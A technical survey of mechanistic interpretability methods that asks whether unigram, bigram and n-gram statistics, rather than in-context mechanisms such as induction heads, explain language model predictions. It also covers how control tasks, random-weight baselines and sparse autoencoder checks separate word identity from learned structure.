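# Token frequency and shallow statistics mistaken for in-context mechanisms in language models

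## N-gram statistics, repetition and in-context circuits

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, whose distinctive component, the attention head, moves information from one position in the text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have found components in transformers that appear to derive an answer from the prompt. Some of the behaviour they offer as evidence has simpler explanations. The predicted word may just be a common word, the word that usually comes next, or one that appeared a few lines earlier.

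Researchers disagree about how much of a language model's behavior simple statistics can explain. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that a single model contains both crude counting rules and much more elaborate mechanisms. They reject the deflationary view that a language model is only a word-counting machine of unprecedented size, but they also avoid the opposite extreme. For them, the important question is which mechanism does a given job. The model's answer alone is seldom enough to tell.

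### Tokens and their counts

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common way of choosing them is byte-pair encoding. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) explains that the procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Common strings end up as one token, while rarer strings stay split into several.

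Unigram frequency is how often a token occurs in the training data, regardless of what comes before it. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that followed the law exactly, the most common token would make up nearly 9 per cent of all text, and the top hundred about 45 per cent. Real text deviates from the law at both ends of the ranking, though Berman and Stapleton found that token frequencies move closer to it as the tokenizer makes more merges. A Zipf-like curve is not evidence of linguistic skill, since, as *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, purely random text has a similar one. Because token frequencies vary so widely, experimenters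 often group tokens with similar training frequencies into bands before comparing a model's performance on them.

Bigram statistics record how often each token follows a given previous token. "Obama" is rare overall but very likely after "Barack". Even a very simple model can use this kind of pattern. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers, which maps each token's embedding directly to next-token predictions. Because this model can't move information between positions, it can at best approximate the bigram statistics of its training data. Every larger transformer contains the same direct path, which tends to fill in the bigrams that more general rules miss.

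An n-gram rule takes the last few tokens and predicts the token that most often followed the same sequence in the training data. Given "The best pet is a", it predicts "dog" over "cat" if "dog" completed that phrase more often.

All these counts come from the training data, and training leaves some trace of them in the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. The prompt supplies a separate set of counts, which the model can only obtain by reading it. The in-context unigram is a token's share of the prompt so far. The in-context bigram is the share of occasions in the prompt on which one token came straight after another. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, write the in-context bigram estimate as

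$$\hat{p}(j \mid i) = \frac{1 + N_{ij}}{V + N_i}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of times token *j* has followed token *i* in the prompt, $N_i$ is the number of earlier occurrences of *i*, and $V$ is the number of possible tokens. The added 1 keeps unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero. With an alphabet of ten tokens, a single sighting of *i* then *j* lifts *j* to 2/11, against 1/11 for every other token.

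A repetition prior raises the probability of any token already seen in the context, regardless of what preceded it. Words tend to recur within a text (a page that mentions a cat once will probably mention it again), so this prior improves a model's predictions.

In-context learning is any improvement in prediction that comes from the prompt, without a change to the weights. The term covers few-shot learning, such as when a model picks up a translation task from three examples in its prompt. It also covers cases where a model predicts better only because it tracks which words recur in the prompt.

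### Attention heads and the induction circuit

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that the part of a head that determines where it attends is separable from the part that determines what it copies.

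"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that models with a single attention layer devote most of their heads' capacity to copying. By its measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were copying heads. A copying head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raises their probability. It therefore favors repeating tokens from the context, guided by bigram statistics from the training corpus, but it has no record of how those tokens were used earlier.

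A model with two layers can use a better method. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task. The induction circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat, the dog ran, the cat".

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position that holds "sat" now also carries a mark meaning "the word before this was *cat*". The position that holds "ran" carries a mark for "dog".
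2. In the later layer, an induction head at the final "cat" finds the position whose mark matches the current token. That position holds "sat". The head copies "sat" towards the output and so raises its probability.

The first head must be in an earlier layer than the second, because the second can find the mark only once it is there. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction head typically attends to the first token of the text and contributes little.

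Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads implement an algorithm rather than a stored table of n-gram counts, since the rule "A was followed by B, so after A predict B" applies whatever A and B are. They propose that circuits of this kind produce most in-context learning in large models. They identify the heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where corpus counts are useless.

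When a token has occurred several times with different successors, an induction circuit has more than one token it could copy. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a circuit in a trained transformer that attends to all the positions after earlier occurrences of the current token and outputs the distribution of tokens found there, which is the in-context bigram distribution. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) adds that such circuits can also give some weight to positions where only part of the preceding context matches, much as classical n-gram models smooth their estimates. An induction circuit therefore also relies on counts, but it takes them from the context, while a corpus bigram takes them from the training data. It differs from a repetition prior because it takes account of what came before each token.

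### Four predictors on one prompt

An example with invented counts shows the difference. In this example, "cat" occurs 1,000 times in a training corpus of a million words, and the prompt is "the cat sat, the dog ran, the cat", which has eight words.

| Candidate next word | Occurrences in the corpus | Occurrences after "cat" in the corpus | Occurrences in the prompt | Occurrences after "cat" in the prompt |
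|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60,000 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| is | 10,000 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1,200 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ran | 400 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| sat | 300 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Only induction predicts "sat" as the next word. Corpus unigram statistics predict "the", which makes up 6 per cent of the corpus, and corpus bigram statistics predict "is", which follows "cat" 15 per cent of the time. A repetition prior raises the probability of all five different words in the prompt, but does not distinguish "sat" from "ran". If it also weights each word by how often it appears in the prompt, it becomes an in-context unigram and predicts "the".

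A model can answer "sat" without induction by combining the repetition prior with corpus bigrams, as the copying heads of one-layer models do. Of the five words already seen, "sat" follows "cat" most often in the corpus, with 20 of the 38 relevant occurrences. The answer alone is therefore not enough to show that the model has an induction circuit.

Swapping the verbs makes the explanations give different predictions. In "the cat ran, the dog sat, the cat", induction gives "ran". Repetition combined with corpus bigrams still gives "sat", because each word occurs as often as before and the corpus has not changed.

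All four predictors favour "the" as the next word in the prompt "the cat sat on the mat, the dog slept on". It is the most common word in the corpus and, let us suppose, the most common word after "on". It is also the most frequent word in the prompt, where it occurs three times, and it followed "on" the last time "on" appeared. A model that answers correctly could be using any of the four predictors, and testing it on more prompts of this type would not show which. The same problem arises with real text. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives the example of "Avada", which is usually followed by "Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter. Once the phrase has appeared in a prompt, a stored bigram and an induction head both predict the second word.

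Experimenters can avoid this problem by generating the text themselves. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) used sequences of characters generated from the bigram statistics of a Shakespeare corpus, except that a few trigger characters were each always followed by a particular output character, drawn anew for each sequence. The corpus therefore held no information about which output went with which trigger. After the first occurrence of a pair, a two-layer transformer predicted the output with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent.

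The lower figure matters as much as the higher ones. A one-layer model cannot form an induction circuit, yet it scored far above the less than 2 per cent expected from random guessing among the 65 characters. A model can therefore score far above chance without the circuit, even on a task built to require the prompt.

Bietti and colleagues also observed that a simplified version of the model learned corpus bigrams first and developed the induction head later in training. The finished circuit still depended partly on its training data. The induction head responded only to the characters that had served as triggers in training when the triggers were fixed, but to any repeated character when they varied. With varying triggers, the model therefore had to reconcile a prediction from the prompt with one from the corpus, and it often chose the prompt's prediction when the corpus made that character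 unlikely.

### Probes and ablations

Researchers who want more than the model's output often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activations (the vectors it computes as it runs). If the probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from those activations, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the property instead. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Control tasks, which give words random labels, are one check on what a probe can learn by itself.

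Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's output to see what depends on it. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with everything else overwritten. Barez and colleagues report that small circuits rarely pass both tests, and that circuits typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Ablation shows that a component matters on the chosen prompts, but not what it computes. On the prompt "the cat sat, the dog ran, the cat", removing a head that copies any plausible earlier word could lower the probability of "sat" just as removing an induction head would. The choice of prompt therefore matters as much in ablation studies as in studies of outputs alone.

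### Four possible verdicts

When a simpler statistic might explain model behavior credited to an in-context mechanism, a good control can lead to one of four verdicts. Different verdicts can apply to different parts of the same claim.

1. The statistic replaces the credited mechanism. If a model continues "cat" in the same way whatever the earlier text contained, corpus counts are enough to explain the continuation and the claim about reading the prompt fails.
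2. A simpler in-context mechanism replaces a grander one. Here the prompt does make a difference, but through less than the original claim supposed. A model that seems to have inferred a task from examples might only be repeating words that the examples contained.
3. The mechanism is real but depends on frequency. An induction circuit could copy common words reliably and falter on rare ones. The circuit would survive as an explanation, while the statement that it works whatever A and B are would need a limit.
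4. The apparent frequency effect is itself an artefact. Rare words differ from common ones in more than their rarity. Elhage and colleagues observed that a less common word such as "Ralph" is often one token when a space precedes it and two, "R" and "alph", when none does, as at the start of a paragraph. An experimenter who compared common and rare names in that position could be comparing the copying of one token with the copying of two, and might put the difference down to frequency.

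## Next-token predictions that n-gram rules reproduce

Counts from the training data can reproduce a large share of a language model's ordinary predictions from only the last few tokens of the prompt. If this base rate is high, a correct continuation of natural text is weak evidence for an induction circuit or any other mechanism that uses more of the prompt.

### Matching a transformer with counting rules

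Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built several hundred counting rules and looked for the one that best matched a transformer's prediction at each position in a text. Each rule uses at most the last seven tokens, and can keep, drop or marginalise over each one. Marginalising over a token means accepting any token in its place.

Take the context "the tired dog". A rule that keeps all three words looks up what followed "the tired dog" in the training data. A rule that drops "tired" looks up what followed "the dog". A rule that marginalises over "tired" pools whatever followed "the brown dog", "the old dog" and every other phrase of that shape. The probability it gives to a next token *t* is

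$$R(t) = \frac{\#\{\text{the} \;*\; \text{dog} \; t\}}{\#\{\text{the} \;*\; \text{dog} \;*\}}$$

where # is the number of matching stretches of training text and the asterisk stands for any single token. If the pattern occurs 200 times and "slept" comes next in 30 of them, "slept" gets 15 per cent. Rules like this are useful on new text, where the exact sequence may never have occurred in training.

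By Nguyen's count there are 378 distinct rules with up to seven tokens of context. The comparison then works as follows.

1. The transformer reads a text that was not in its training data and gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. Each rule gives its own probabilities for the same position, using counts from the transformer's training data.
3. Nguyen selects the rule whose probabilities are closest to the transformer's.
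4. If that rule and the transformer have the same most likely token, the position counts as a match. The share of matches is the top-1 agreement.

Nguyen ran this on a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The table gives the agreement for the full set of rules and for smaller sets.

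| Rules available | Number of rules | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or marginalise each token | 378 | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Keep or drop each token | 128 | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Keep an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 8 | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| One fixed rule | 1 | 56.7% | 43.9% |

The best n-gram rule agreed with the models' predictions more often than the models correctly predicted the next token, which they did 69.6 per cent of the time on TinyStories and 54.9 per cent on Wikipedia.

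### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

The main weakness is in step 3, where Nguyen chooses a rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. Someone who had to pick the rule in advance could hardly do as well, so 78.9 and 67.7 per cent are best treated as upper bounds.

Nguyen uses an extreme example to show that choosing a rule freely for each prediction can produce meaningless agreement. If there were one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty, one of them would always agree with the model. To guard against this, Nguyen also compares the full sets of probabilities. When a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, a rule that is certain of one of them misplaces half of its probability. For the real rules on TinyStories, the misplaced share fell from 74 per cent with one token of context to 27 per cent with seven.

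That excludes the trivial case. But some of the fall was guaranteed, because a longer context limit adds rules without removing any, so the closest match cannot get worse. A harder test would be to fill 378 rules with counts from unrelated contexts, choose among them just as freely, and measure how often the best one agreed with the model.

The bottom row of the table uses a fixed rule called stupid backoff. It finds the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs anywhere in the training data, and predicts the token that followed that run most often. The top row is more than 20 percentage points higher on both datasets, and that gap is the most that choosing freely among rules could have added. It probably added less, because backoff is crude and Nguyen left out more refined n-gram models for simplicity. On Wikipedia, a good rule fixed in advance would probably match between 44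 and 68 per cent of the model's top predictions.

Nguyen calls the method descriptive, not explanatory, because it doesn't predict which rule will fit. A match also doesn't show how the model reached its answer, which may have come from an induction head, as with "Avada Kedavra". Some mismatches may reflect corpus patterns longer than seven tokens rather than in-context mechanisms.

Agreement between the n-gram rules and the models' predictions on TinyStories stayed at about 78 per cent as model size increased from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, although the larger model predicted the text better. Those are small models by current standards, and the test used plain stories and encyclopedia articles. Nguyen expects such rules to fail on a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

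### One set of weights for every word

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the log-probability that a model gives to the actual next word. They used the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the context. For each model at each stage of training, they fitted a single set of weights and applied it to every word, rather than choosing a rule for each prediction.

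The analysis covered more than 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. None of the test sentences appeared in the models' training data. The fit was best early in training, when the three quantities explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in log-probability, depending on the model. After the first few dozen steps (slightly more in the two smallest models), they always explained at least half of the variation. The results were almost the same for words held back from the fitting.

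This is stronger evidence than Nguyen's, because a fixed formula has far less freedom to fit the model's behavior. It measures something different, though, since explaining half of the variation in log-probability is not the same as reproducing half of the predictions. And because n-gram counts predict text well, any other good predictor will correlate with them, however it works.

The fit fell most in the largest models, late in training, when they already outperformed the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger models had begun to use more complex cues.

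### Unigrams, then bigrams, then neither

During training, models' predictions come to resemble unigram statistics first and bigram statistics later. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two transformers and two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At intervals during training, they measured how far each model's predictions were from the corpus's unigram and bigram distributions. All four models first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while continuing to approach the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too.

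Early in training, the LSTM's predictions of the rare word "lollipop" moved towards the level that frequency alone would give, even though that level was worse than chance. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, which gives "lollipop" a higher probability than its frequency warrants. General improvement alone therefore can't explain the shift. Frequency also explained over 90 per cent of the variation in when the models learned a word, compared with about 1 per cent in children.

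The transformers had no built-in reason to favour neighbouring tokens, since their information about word position was random at the start. Chang and Bergen therefore suggested that the order may come from the task of predicting words. Michaelov and colleagues later supported this suggestion by finding the same progression, up to 5-grams, in transformers and in two designs without the usual attention heads. Models trained on synthetic sequences also go through a similar progression.

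A model may still encode a statistic after its predictions have moved away from it. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that in fully trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, a single direction in the model's internal vector space encodes the unigram distribution. In Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, the direction is absent at the start and appears within a few thousand steps.

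### Bigram subnetworks

Bigram statistics persist too, and Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found a small set of weights that can produce them. They froze all the weights of a trained model and multiplied each by an adjustable mask value between 0 and 1. They then trained only the mask values to make the model's output match the corpus bigram distribution while keeping as few weights active as possible. Training pushed every mask value towards 0 or 1, so the final mask either deleted or kept each weight. They did not mask the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores.

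The procedure worked on every model tested, up to about a billion parameters. In every case, the best subnetwork's surprisals (the negative log probabilities it gave to the actual next tokens) had a correlation above 0.95 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. The correlation levelled off at roughly 10 million active weights, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.96.

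More of these weights lay in the first MLP layer than in any other part of the network. An MLP layer processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues had traced bigram statistics to the direct path from embedding to output, so the new result places much of the bigram computation slightly later. It also fits the full models, where the first layer turns the vectors sharply away from the current token and towards the next one.

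Training a mask, like training a probe, may create the structure it appears to find. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, especially after inserting trained embeddings. These subnetworks matched bigram predictions less closely than those in trained models, but they show that a high correlation alone is not enough to establish that a trained model uses the selected weights for bigrams.

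The ablation results are better evidence that the weights matter. When Chang and Bergen removed only the bigram subnetwork, the model produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. Removing the same number of random weights from each layer had almost no effect. They also trained a mask to preserve the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. In Pythia 1B, the resulting subnetwork contained 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

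The weights are important, and on their own they can produce bigram predictions, but it is less clear that this is their function in the full model. If the first layer prepares vectors that every later layer needs, deleting part of it would badly damage the output even if no later layer used a bigram prediction. Induction would probably suffer too, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much of a given answer came from bigrams.

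### Frequent words in the early layers

Language models learn simple statistics before more complex ones, and a trained model's layers may follow a similar order each time it predicts a token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues argue in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026) that early layers guess common words and later layers correct them. They gave four open models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded which token ranked highest at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80 per cent of those first-layer guesses with another token.

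A middle layer produces a vector rather than a token, so researchers need a probe to turn that vector into next-token probabilities. The simplest probe, LogitLens, applies the model's own last step to the vector. Gupta and colleagues used TunedLens, which first applies a linear map to the vector and adds a constant vector. Researchers train the map and the constant separately for each layer to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible.

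That training alone could produce frequent words. If a layer's vector held no information about the next token, TunedLens would do best by always giving the average of the model's final predictions, in which very common tokens have the highest probabilities. The constant vector could supply this average, particularly if a single direction is enough to encode the unigram distribution, as *The Direction of Ignorance* found. Common words would then fill the top ranks even if the layer had no preference for them.

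With LogitLens, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the early layers, the opposite of what the trained probe shows. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to LogitLens's well-known failure to decode early layers. They are probably right about LogitLens, but their own result still depends on the trained probe, so they ran several checks on it.

They find that TunedLens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, and conclude that it doesn't inflate common tokens. But a probe that had learned only these averages would also pass this test. They also argue that a bias in the probe should appear at every layer, since all the layers' probes have the same training objective. This doesn't follow either, because a probe relies less on the average when the vector contains better information, as it does in later layers, so the bias could be weaker there.

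Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They cut the influence of the word "the" on the probe's training by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer token. "The" remained the second most common top guess in the early layers. If the probe had only learned how often "the" occurs, it should have ranked the word much lower after this change. However, they changed the weight of only one word, and whatever raised the other common words may also have raised "the". Shuffling the vectors between prompts before training the probe would be a more direct control, because it would show how often the probe guesses frequent tokens when the vectors are unrelated to the prompts.

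The evidence indicates that a linear probe can recover little about the final answer from the first layer and mostly predicts common words. Whether the model itself predicts those words at that layer remains open. Even if it does, they may not be unigram guesses, because the most likely word after a given word is often a very common one. A first layer that computed bigrams would therefore also rank many frequent tokens highest.

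### N-gram baselines on the model's own training data

An n-gram baseline is most informative when it is trained on exactly the same text as the model and evaluated on the same test. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, built such baselines for small transformers (11.5 million parameters). They tested whether a model picks the right pronoun after a name. The model should prefer "she" to "he" after "Sue cried because", and "he" after "Tom cried because", where "he" is also the more common pronoun in their corpus of web text.

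One model trained on the web text got 94 per cent of the girls' names right by step 925. By step 3,500 it got almost none right, though it still got all the boys' names right and the training data had not changed. A preference for the more common word had replaced a rule that depended on the context, so training doesn't always move a model away from simple statistics.

For each model, Li and Sreedhar counted n-grams on the exact token stream it had trained on, and scored a 2-gram and a 5-gram backoff rule on the same items. On the web text, the 2-gram rule failed on every girl's name and succeeded on every boy's name, because the name was outside its context and it always predicted "he". The transformer ended training with nearly the same scores. Corpus bigrams can therefore account for its final answers on this test, but not for its earlier success.

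Models trained on TinyStories kept the rule. The 5-gram baseline got every girl's name right, which on its own would suggest that short-range counts are enough to learn the rule. But it got only a third of the boys' names right, so it apparently favoured "she" regardless of the name. The transformers passed both halves of the test, but the girls' names alone would not have distinguished them from the baseline. The samples are small, with only twelve girls' names in the held-out pronoun test, but the gap between the baseline's scores on the two halves is wide.

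The baseline also helped when Li and Sreedhar edited the training data. They added to the web text many sentences in which other girls' names came before "she", to see whether the transformer would recover the rule. The 5-gram scores stayed exactly the same however many sentences they added, so the new sentences had not revealed the test answers through short word sequences. The transformer did not recover the rule, which it could have done only by generalising across names.

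Baselines like these require access to the training data, which many developers keep private. *The COUNT* (2026) includes a release of n-gram counts from all of Dolma 3, a large open corpus, so researchers can run the same comparison on models trained on it.

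## Grammar probes that read word identity or probability

Simple statistics can explain a probe's accuracy, just as they can explain a model's predictions. A part-of-speech probe that can tell which word an activation belongs to could score well by memorising each word's usual tag, because "the" is almost always a determiner and "cats" is almost always a plural noun. Only words like "love", which is a noun in "love hurts" and a verb in "they love jazz", require any analysis of the sentence.

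### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives each word type (each distinct word, however often it occurs) one random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. If "love" draws the tag for adverbs, every "love" counts as an adverb. A language model can't have learned these labels from its training text, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

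$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. The real task was to label words with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 (97.2 − 71.2). A multilayer probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra flexibility raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control.

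| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Multilayer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | Multilayer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | Multilayer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

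Low selectivity shows that the multilayer probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. The probe also had far more capacity than it needed. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy stayed at 97.2 per cent on the real task but fell to 80.6 per cent on the control. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, randomly disables parts of the probe during training. It left selectivity at about 4 percentage points.

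Earlier studies found that probes identify parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. But probes on the second layer are more selective. The first layer is closer to the original word vectors, so its probes may be more accurate because they can identify the word more easily.

With a multilayer probe, the untrained layers scored 97.1 per cent, a little above ELMo's trained second layer. The control scores suggest that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained layer, and so more on something ELMo had learned. Judged by accuracy alone, training would seem to have taught that layer nothing about parts of speech.

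The control task can rule out memorising arbitrary labels, but high selectivity doesn't show that the network analysed the sentence. Words with the same usual tag may have similar vectors before the network uses any context. A linear probe could then label most nouns correctly from the word vectors alone and still do badly on the control task's random labels.

### What a control task measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the whole approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that a network almost certainly gives a different vector to every word in every different sentence, so the vectors determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding the answer, and researchers should use the most accurate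 probe they can train.

They also criticised the control task. It removes ambiguity by giving each word the same label in every sentence, so "love" can't be a noun in one and a verb in another. The ideal solver is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

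The argument about information is sound, but it leaves little to learn from asking whether activations contain grammar. Researchers usually want to know how easily the rest of the model could use the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is a separate question and urge the field to define ease of extraction properly. Their defence of memorisation works if the claim is that a model stores which words are nouns, but memorised tags are not fair evidence that it works out a word's role from the sentence.

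They tested the second claim more directly by comparing vectors from BERT, a transformer that uses the words on both sides, with a baseline of fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In English, the fastText vector reduces uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and the BERT vector reduces it to 0.23. Word identity therefore accounts for 89 per cent of the original uncertainty, and context for about another 4 per cent. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. It did worse in the other six, which would be impossible with perfect probes and probably reflects limited training data.

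Context helped more when the probe had to label the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. BERT beat fastText on this task in all eleven languages, though by at most 12 per cent of the original uncertainty. For part-of-speech probes, word identity explains most of the success once credited to an analysis of the sentence, and context adds a little in some languages.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) raised a further objection through an experiment with GPT-2, an early transformer. It compared ordinary probes with a method that places 200 adjustable vectors before the text and trains them so that GPT-2 itself outputs the right label. It tested both methods on the trained model and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values.

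| Method | Real tags, trained (%) | Random tags, trained (%) | Real tags, reset (%) | Random tags, reset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model. On the reset model, however, it barely beat the 12.6 per cent accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. If only the probe mattered, resetting the model should have made no difference.

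This shows that a control task does not isolate what the probe contributes. Comparisons between probes on the same activations are less affected, because the gap between linear and multilayer probes still reflects their capacity to memorise. Comparisons between models or layers are harder to interpret, because a low control score may mean only that words are hard to tell apart.

On the reset GPT-2, both ordinary probes scored only 2 to 3 points higher on real tags than on random ones, so nearly all of their success there could be memorisation. GPT-2's training raised their accuracy on real tags by about 50 points, so it clearly made parts of speech much easier to read from the model. However, this comparison can't separate what the model learned about words from what it learned about sentences. Experiments that probe for facts stated in a prompt also need to separate the two.

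### Networks with random weights

An untrained network is a useful baseline only if it is clear which parts the experimenter randomised. Control accuracy fell sharply when Li and colleagues reset GPT-2, but it rose when Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's layers with untrained ones. It probably rose because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which the random layers passed along with little loss. Li and colleagues reset the word vectors too. They also trained each probe for a single pass through the data, which may not have been enough for it to memorise words from less orderly vectors.

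The same baseline now matters for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activation vectors from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses. There are tens of thousands of features, so researchers often have another language model describe the texts that activate a feature, then test how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

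*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Some versions were fully randomised, and one kept the trained token embeddings. Description scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially at the larger sizes. High scores on their own are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

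Word identity is probably responsible again. Even in a random network, a token has the same input vector each time it occurs, so a feature can respond to that token alone. A description of such a feature, like "active on the word *cat*", is easy to write and verify. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

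They did find a difference in how many distinct tokens activate each feature. In the random models, features at every layer responded to only one or a few tokens, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range. This would be expected if the trained models had learned more abstract features, but a feature that responds to many unrelated tokens would score just as high.

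In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B as trained but fixed parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. On Gemma, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a single feature had to predict a concept such as the sentiment of a text, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

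Most of the close matches came from a version whose directions were not very random. Training could turn each direction up to about 37 degrees from its starting value (a cosine similarity of 0.8), so the autoencoder could still learn a great deal. A turn of that size can bring a direction to a similarity of 0.6 with one that was unrelated at the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the autoencoder explained only 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent after full training, and was clearly worse at editing facts in the model's output. It still matched full training on the single-feature test in at least one setting, so that test is the least trustworthy.

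Korznikov and colleagues also found a frequency effect in artificial data, where they knew the true features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while explaining 71 per cent of the variation. A rare feature contributes so little to the total error that an autoencoder can leave it out and still score well.

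### Grammaticality and string probability

A probe trained to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones can't succeed by memorising a tag for each word, but it could rely on string probability, the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so the probe may have learned to detect improbable sentences instead. However, a grammatical sentence can also be very unlikely, such as "The bishop's porcupine resented the marmalade", and some grammatical errors are common, such as the agreement error in "the keys to the cabinet is on the table".

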